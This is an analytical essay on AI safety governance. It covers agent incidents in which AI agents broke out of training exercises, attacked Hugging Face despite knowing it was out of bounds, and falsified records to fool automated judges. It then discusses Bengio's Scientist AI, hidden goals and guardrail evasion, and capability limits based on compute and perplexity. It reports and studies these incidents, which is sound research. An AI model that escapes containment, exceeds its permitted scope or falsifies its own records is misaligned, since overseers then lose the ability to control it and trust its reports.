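OpenAI's written instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw. The problem was that some tasks couldn't be done that way and that earlier training had rewarded shortcuts. Anthropic's instructions were vaguer, and in at least two of its incidents the original task had become impossible. The research model's replays suggest that a working way to give up might have prevented its break-in. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before or during its own break-in.

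The number of agents mattered only in OpenAI's case. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't use what the submission reveals about the scoring, but other agents could learn from it through the message board. Agents worked alone in all of Anthropic's incidents, so a break-in doesn't require a large group, though an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face probably does.

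Running more agents also makes rare behaviour more likely to appear in at least one of them. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that the first three incidents accounted for six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 30,000 runs would have about a 72% chance of including at least one such case if the runs were independent. The runs aren't fully independent, since four of the six repeated the same exercise and made the same mistake. If the agents can talk to each other, one that finds a way out can also show hundreds of others.

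### A failure of alignment, security or generality?

Some researchers see the incidents as failures of alignment that will get worse as models become more capable. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic uses similar language about its own incidents and cites them as a reason to slow development of the most advanced models.

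This reading combines two claims: that more capable models can do more damage when they misbehave, and that they misbehave more often. The evidence for the first is much better. OpenAI's agents got through defences that would have stopped weaker agents, whereas the re-enactments show no steady rise in misbehaviour with capability, and the rate of severe harm fell sharply between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

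Training choices explain at least some of the variation. Anthropic developed exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the one without because its employees found it much more usable. It now thinks this was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of these exercises scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model scored about 4.1. Anthropic still hasn't found the root cause of the bias, which did not become more common during training. So the trend could improve or worsen, depending on whether training methods keep up with what the models can do.

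A second reading is that the incidents were mainly failures of security. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued in September 2026 that the failure was mainly one of security. Much evidence supports this reading. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned, and OpenAI had weeks of warning signs. According to TechSpot, Anthropic initially spoke of a "failure of operational security".

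But better containment would have limited what the models could do without changing what they were inclined to do. The clearest evidence that this inclination matters comes from a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Accidental access therefore can't explain what happened in that test. Most useful agents also need access to the outside world, so their owners can't rely on isolation to prevent unauthorised actions.

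Security and alignment also overlap in OpenAI's remedies. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that its customers use, and the models' tendency to break into out-of-bounds systems in ExploitGym fell by more than 99%. The instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, so they work partly by changing its behaviour.

Archer and Suhendra offered a third reading in October 2026, that the incidents revealed a limit of generality rather than a rebellion. Anthropic's findings give this reading some support. Many of the company's training tasks take place in simulations, and it suspects that its models have become too quick to assume they are in one when unsure. If so, a habit that was accurate in training failed on the real internet.

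The models also had trouble following a rule over a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 during replays that only the named systems were in bounds, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A model rebelling against its instructions would be unlikely to obey them so often right after reading them. The agents at both companies also showed little sign of seeking anything for themselves or other agents beyond success in their exercises.

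Still, a failure to generalise can't be the whole explanation. Copies of Mythos 5 could tell that most of the evidence came from real systems, so the model had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and then joined in. Better understanding of unfamiliar situations wouldn't have stopped them, because they already understood this one well enough. They also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, although Wijk and colleagues found that they were almost always trying to fool the automated judge and only rarely a human.

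## Scientist AI, a proposal to keep capability and remove agency

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, wants to build AI that understands a great deal but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who explains the world without trying to change it. If agency is the main reason to worry about AI, such a system should be much safer than an equally capable agent.

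### What Scientist AI would leave out

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which is close to capability. Affordances are the scope to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities doesn't, but it would gain a slight preference if its training weighted one category twice as heavily as another.

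*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances (means of acting on the world) and goal-directedness to pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. This makes capability one of the necessary conditions, and the paper argues that the danger from agents grows with it, because a more capable agent is more likely to break free and can do more damage afterwards. The paper proposes eliminating goal-directedness and limiting affordances because people want to keep intelligence. This choice depends on what would be lost by removing each part, and it doesn't imply that agency contributes more to the danger than capability does.

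Agency in this sense is also different from operational autonomy. A Scientist AI could answer a million questions overnight with nobody checking the answers, and it would still have no goals. Goal-directedness also doesn't require autonomy over ends, since the paperclip maximiser pursues a goal it did not choose.

### How it would answer a question about a drug

Today's language models first learn to continue text that people wrote, and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think both stages can produce unwanted goals. A model that imitates people can pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Training on approval rewards a model for its effect on the reader, as when it rewarded GPT-4o for flattery.

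Scientist AI would start by relabelling the data. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched to build the system, calls this step contextualisation in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Suppose a company claims on its website that its new drug lowers blood pressure. The dataset records only that the company said so, and when. The claim might be explained by the drug working or by the company's wish to sell it, but both are unobserved. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and mathematical proofs go into the data as facts.

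A world model then generates theories that could explain the data. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. The prior favours simple theories by halving with each extra bit needed to state the theory. An inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions using these weights. Nobody can list every possible theory, so in practice a neural network would approximate the average.

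Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's blood pressure will fall within three months of starting the drug, and the world model has three theories. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Prior weight | Probability it gives to the trial data | Product | Chance that the patient improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works in most people | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 80% |
| It works only in people with a certain gene | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 40% |
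| It does not work | 4 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 10% |

The gene theory takes two more bits to state than either of the others, so its prior is a quarter as large. The products add up to 1, so they can serve directly as the weights. The answer is 0.6 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 61%. A system that used only the best theory would give 80%. Bengio and colleagues regard such overconfidence as a safety hazard, because a theory that the system ignores may be the one that predicts harm.

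They expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the correct average, making Scientist AI both more accurate and safer. They expect the opposite for agents. If they are right, whether greater capability is dangerous depends on whether the system has goals.

### Predicting an outcome and bringing it about

Suppose the drug company now asks about two ways of running its next trial. If the company reports every patient's result, the system predicts a 40% chance that regulators will approve the drug. If it quietly drops the patients who respond badly, the predicted chance is 70%. Scientist AI would report both numbers and do nothing more. An agent with the goal of getting the drug approved could make the same predictions, but it would then drop the patients. It would also have a reason to tell the doctor that the drug works 95% of the time, since enthusiastic doctors might help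 get the drug approved.

Scientist AI is supposed to have no such reason, because its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. Training compares the system's probabilities with a fixed set of data, and developers are not allowed to choose between two versions based on how well each did after release. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over several answers.

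A system rewarded for accuracy can still have opportunities to steer events. Suppose investors will fund a large drug trial only if the system forecasts at least a 50% chance that the drug will be on sale by 2030. If it forecasts 70%, they fund the trial, and the chance really is 70%. If it forecasts 5%, they don't, and the chance really is 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once the investors had read it, so a system free to choose between them could decide whether the trial takes place.

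The 2025 proposal suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has a single answer, but the answer may be wrong if investors do see the forecast. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead let separate program code choose among the self-consistent forecasts. Somebody still has to choose the criteria the code uses, but they are explicit and people can audit them.

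### Checking what another system wants to do

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. Suppose an agent that manages a drug trial proposes to double the dose for patients who haven't improved, and a safety rule forbids serious harm. The guardrail works out the plausible readings of the rule, then estimates a 6% chance that the higher dose will make a patient faint and a 0.5% chance that it will cause permanent injury. If the limit is 2% and fainting could reasonably count as serious harm, the guardrail blocks the action, even though the rule would allow it if only permanent injury counted.

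The system can check its own answers in the same way. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. It then estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would cause serious harm, compares that with the risk of not answering, and withholds the answer.

Existing language models provide some evidence that separating judging from acting helps. The models in the SEAM experiments often took harmful actions that they had advised against, and separate copies of Mythos 5 were much better than the original at recognising real systems. But these judges were ordinary models, with whatever goals their training had given them, so the evidence supports having a separate judge more than it supports the claim that the judge must have no goals.

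Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the agent it checks, since a cleverer agent might get round it. Small risks can accumulate too. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 1%, and each answer that the guardrail releases raises the odds by 1%. One answer raises the risk only to about 1.01%, but if the effects compound over 500 answers, the risk reaches about 59%. The 2026 paper acknowledges that many individually acceptable answers could combine in this way, and that a real deployment would have to check their total effect. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (hereafter *AI Safety*, 2026) treats the predictor as one layer of protection among several, for example when an agent proposes to install a software patch.

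### What LawZero has built so far

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. A year later it had about 40 staff, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate aim was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, and it had not decided what its eventual product would be. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

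LawZero's main result so far is the mathematical safety argument in the 2026 paper. The paper sets requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished method, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models, which could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and identify which sentence was affected. These results bear on whether models can tell that they are in training, but the experiments didn't test Scientist AI. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the system as under development.

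We therefore can't yet compare a Scientist AI with an agent of the same capability. It also isn't clear that a Scientist AI could be built. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had so far tried its methods for generating theories only in particular domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the approach an "architectural" bet that developers can direct growing capability toward explanation rather than agency. The proposal's short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, which is easier but brings back the kind of training that Scientist AI was designed to avoid.

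### Could it acquire goals anyway?

GPT-4o learned to flatter people though nobody intended it to, and training for accurate prediction might also produce unintended goals. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that hidden goals would be at a disadvantage. If a theory needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda, its prior probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A network with limited computing power would also make worse predictions if it used some of that power for secret plans. These pressures make hidden goals less likely but don't rule them out, and the pressure from limited computing power should weaken as the network grows.

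The 2026 paper tries to put a bound on the risk. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit. The argument sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how well they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most that training can multiply the share in a band. Then

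probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by 100 million, the bound would be one in ten, which is too high to give much reassurance.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, the harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They give this figure only to show scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

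The errors could easily have a common cause. If the network had learned to favour the chatbot's interests over its users', that single fault could produce all 10,000 errors. We would then need to know how likely training is to produce the fault, and we can't work that out from the very small number for independent errors. Bengio and colleagues answer that training doesn't reward the network for the consequences of deployment, so nothing directly pushes it towards such a fault. This is a good reason to expect C to be smaller than it would be for an agent trained to get results, but it doesn't show how small C is.

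They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The network might also have knowledge that it can't put into words, in which case its explanations would leave out some of what affects its answers. These are doubts about whether developers can remove agency, and more capability makes them more serious because a more capable predictor would be better at concealing a hidden goal.

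### Would people settle for a tool?

Researchers were arguing about AI without agency long before Scientist AI. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned about superintelligence, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent system could work the same way. It would calculate which action would best achieve some result and explain the calculation to its user, whereas an agent would also carry out the action.

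The engineer Eric Drexler developed a related idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that very advanced capabilities could come from many AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could do almost anything people wanted, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

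The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. The economic argument is that a tool has to wait for a person, so a trading firm whose software buys and sells by itself will beat one whose staff must approve each trade. The technical argument is that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. An agent may therefore end up better than a tool even at making predictions.

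Bengio and colleagues reply to the technical argument by suggesting that a Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much each would probably reduce its uncertainty, and people could decide which ones to run. In the drug example, testing patients for the gene would help distinguish between the two leading theories, so it might rank above repeating the original trial. This would probably be slower than letting an agent run the laboratory, but the system wouldn't need an agent's goals to identify a useful experiment.

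The economic argument is harder to answer, and the move to auto mode in Claude Code supports it. Bengio and colleagues themselves say competition between companies and between countries favours more agentic systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope a safer way to get many of the same benefits would make coordination easier.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, rather than from agency alone. A system that predicts protein shapes can be highly intelligent but narrow, a chatbot can be general but need constant supervision, and a self-driving car can be autonomous but limited to roads. Aguirre favours "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three and people's control over it matches its capability.

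Scientist AI would fall within this category. It is meant to be highly intelligent and very general, so almost all of its protection under Aguirre's scheme comes from low autonomy. A narrow medical predictor would have a second protection, because even if somebody connected it to the internet and let it act, it would know little outside medicine. Aguirre also proposes hard limits on computing power, which would restrict capability.

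### When people supply the goal

Turning a Scientist AI into an agent would take little work. A short program could list possible actions, query the AI for the probability that each would get the drug approved, carry out the one most likely to succeed, feed the result back to the AI and repeat. In the drug trial, it would pick the 70% option and drop the patients who had responded badly. The whole system would have a goal even though the predictor never did.

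To address this danger, the 2025 proposal recommends guardrails, security around access to the system, and laws. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, although *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as a current direction of LawZero's research. One advantage of such an agent over most of today's is that its goal would be written in program code that people could read. The goal could still be a bad proxy, as a drug's approval is for its effectiveness. A guardrail might catch the plan to drop patients, but whoever wrote the program could leave the guardrail out.

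This objection concerns capability, because the short program is equally easy to write for any predictor but makes only a weak agent from a weak one. Building a powerful predictor takes enormous effort, but once it exists, someone can add a goal in an afternoon. Removing agency from a powerful system therefore protects people only as long as everyone who controls it keeps agency out.

People can misuse an AI that has no agency. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use Scientist AI to help design biological weapons or to write propaganda tailored to particular voters. More accurate answers would make such plans more dangerous, and keeping the system's affordances low would not help much, since the user would supply the goal and carry out the plan. The guardrail could refuse such questions, as in the toxin example, but the formal safety argument excludes deliberate misuse.

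Even a well-meaning user can get a harmful result by asking the wrong question. A Scientist AI asked to predict patients' costs would repeat the hospital risk score's mistake, though it might predict those costs more accurately. It could also estimate how ill each patient was, because it would treat illness as an unobserved cause of the insurance claims. But someone at the hospital would first have to realise that they should ask about illness rather than cost.

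## What laws, company frameworks and proposed limits measure

Scientist AI would make powerful systems safer by removing their agency, but most rules that already apply to AI developers are based on other criteria. The strictest rules cover a model because of what it can do or how much computation its developer used to train it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes autonomy in its definition of AI but uses capability to identify the models with the widest risks. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An introductory note explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement.

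This requirement is easy to meet. The email assistant would meet it even if a clerk approved every draft, and the hospital risk score probably would too. A spam filter with fixed rules also runs without supervision, and it falls outside the definition mainly because it infers nothing. The word "autonomy" therefore does little to separate dangerous AI from harmless AI.

A different test applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must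 also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the words or parts of words it trains on). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 operations, so the presumption applies. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs about 6.3×10^24 operations, so the presumption doesn't apply.

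The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Property |
|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and training computation | Training scale |
| Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | Capability |
| Test results, including how many tasks the model can do and how well it learns new ones | Capability |
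| Level of autonomy | Probably the ability to work alone |
| Tools the model has access to | Affordances |
| Registered users, and reach in the EU market (presumed high at 10,000 business users) | Deployment scale |

Autonomy appears only as one item in a longer criterion about tests of capability, and no criterion covers whether the model's objective is the right one. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers comply. It lists a model's propensities, including misalignment with human intent, among the sources of risk they should examine. So capability mostly determines which developers have these duties, and alignment is part of what they then have to check.

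The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. The list classifies systems by use and sets no minimum computing power, so a program as simple as the hospital score could qualify if a European public health service used it to decide eligibility. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, context and level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a system needs, but not whether its use is on the list.

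### Training scale as a stand-in for danger

Regulators like training computation because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test requires an existing model. Computation is also expensive, so it is hard to hide and a high threshold spares small companies. It has some connection to danger, since models trained with more computation are usually more capable. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The AI Act uses its threshold in roughly this way, because developers can contest the presumption it creates and the Commission can designate models below it.

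Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. A model that took 3.6×10^25 operations to train would take 4×10^24 two years later. It would be just as dangerous but would fall below the EU's threshold.

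In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. If McCandlish counted computation as the law does, most of the year's Claude models fall outside that definition. This doesn't necessarily exempt Anthropic, because a developer comes under the law as soon as it trains one model above that threshold. The same models could still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

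Training computation also leaves out what happens after training. A model can solve more problems when it has an hour to reason about each one than when it has to answer at once, and a thousand copies can do more work than one, but neither the extra time nor the extra copies add to the training total.

Training scale contributes to misalignment mostly by making models more capable. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, larger agents exploited a flaw that smaller ones missed, but the flaw was in the objective. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's sycophancy by restoring the previous version, without training a smaller model.

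### What happened to "model autonomy"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI rated each one low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if every risk was high or lower.

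The ratings for model autonomy described what a model could do alone. A model rated medium could carry out well-specified digital tasks lasting several hours. One rated high could do new kinds of machine-learning work on OpenAI's own code, or survive and copy itself on outside computers under human direction. One rated critical could survive and copy itself with minimal instruction. The framework used "autonomy" to name a capability, so a model could have been rated high even if its users approved every command it ran.

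In April 2025, OpenAI replaced model autonomy with AI self-improvement in its list of tracked risks. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. The "Critical" level, which is roughly fully automated AI research, requires safeguards during development too. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without assigning them these levels.

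OpenAI's new version also gave five conditions for tracking a risk. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, newly created by AI, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Because measurability is a separate condition from severity, a severe risk that nobody knows how to measure could stay among the research categories.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also used "autonomy" to mean capability. In 2025 it included an autonomy threshold for AI research, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company.

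Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the policy's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It also covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, which it calls "autonomy threat model 1", but assesses this risk through a series of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to act without being noticed. The next are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Later claims concern how well safeguards would limit the damage. The argument depends on capability, inclination and oversight, whereas each updated threshold concerns only capability.

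Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework moved in a similar direction. Its first version, in 2024, had an autonomy level, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself. The 2025 versions instead have levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first when its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are good enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The level depends on a model's ability to evade oversight, regardless of how likely it is to try.

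In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this code would have stopped when its security test proved impossible. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

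The code has no threshold, because it sets out how a model should behave at any level of capability. It is closer to OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude than to the frameworks above, so its difference from those frameworks doesn't show that Microsoft disagrees with the other companies about what is dangerous. None of these documents adopts Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to stop at partial autonomy.

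### A limit for even a perfectly aligned system

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on capability itself in *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on 30 November 2026. AI companies would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

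Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI proposes basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. It had paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

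Altman and Brockman wrote that even if developers built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, capability is a source of danger even when the system never departs from what people want.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reached the opposite conclusion, that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable by its developer. The disagreement depends largely on what control means. If people want to remain in charge, a perfectly aligned system will accept their corrections, and in that sense they control it. But they may not understand its plans well enough to know what to correct. Suppose it proposes a thousand changes to a country's tax system and explains each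 one honestly. Officials who can't follow the explanations can still reject changes, but they will be doing little better than guessing.

The off-switch game makes this worry more precise. The robot that was 90% confident in its action stopped deferring once the human erred more than about 18% of the time. If people misjudge simple plans 10% of the time and complicated ones 30% of the time, that robot asks about the simple plans and carries out the complicated ones without asking. A growing gap in understanding can therefore lead a machine to bypass the people it is trying to help.

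If the robot's confidence is justified, people get better results when it acts without asking them, so whether they are harmed depends on how much they value making the decision themselves. A robot that also gave weight to their right to decide might still ask. In practice, nobody can confirm that a system is perfectly aligned. A limit on capability would also protect people if developers wrongly believed they had aligned a system, and this seems to me a stronger argument for the limit than the case of perfect alignment.

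### Perplexity, the proposed yardstick

A limit on capability needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its chief scientist had put this measure forward eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

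Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, we look up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and take the negative natural logarithm. This is the loss for that word. We then average the losses and take the exponential:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

The probabilities below are invented.

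| Next word | Probability from a weaker model | Probability from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| like | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **Average loss** | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| **Perplexity** | 10 | 4 |

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. The stronger model had a perplexity of 4. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

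Companies usually report the average loss, also called log-perplexity. OpenAI measures it on code from its own software. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. The differences look small because they are averages per token. If the last two models divide text into tokens in the same way, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million (e^15) times as probable.

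OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wants common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. The limits would stay in place until developers understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

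### Similar loss, different ability

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, write programs and work as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

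The best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. The table gives their loss and their score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

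Loss is still informative. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, as we would expect from its better predictions. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound, because people mainly need to know that a model isn't more capable than it seems.

If a limit on loss stops companies from improving pretraining any further, they could also build smaller base models and do more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. The reward-hacking experiments give some support to this concern, since reinforcement learning is the stage that pushes a model hardest towards a measured score. A limit on loss is itself a proxy, and companies would have the same incentive to meet it while pursuing what it doesn't measure.

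In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently, but still favours publishing them. The essay also quotes an argument that perplexity is a better guide than training computation, because much of the recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently. A better algorithm can lower a model's loss without adding to the count of operations. However, the EU and California count the computation used for reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

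### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

If models with the same loss keep getting more capable, a limit on loss slows progress without stopping it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov's analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates the size of the effect from 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. The models have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026.

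Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on new text and fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's capability score from log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved as a group. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%.

On these figures, if a limit had held perplexity constant for two years, the best open models would have gained about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and adds that this may still be better than nothing, or even the right amount.

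The estimate might not hold for the leading companies' private models. It also comes from a period without a limit. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more money into other methods, which could speed up progress at fixed perplexity. Measuring perplexity on code, web pages or other text made little difference to the result, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI's scores improved only because newer models train on more code.

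Deliberate evasion is harder to rule out. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, even though the model could be extremely capable at everything else. An inspector would spot this trick easily, but a company might find a subtler one.

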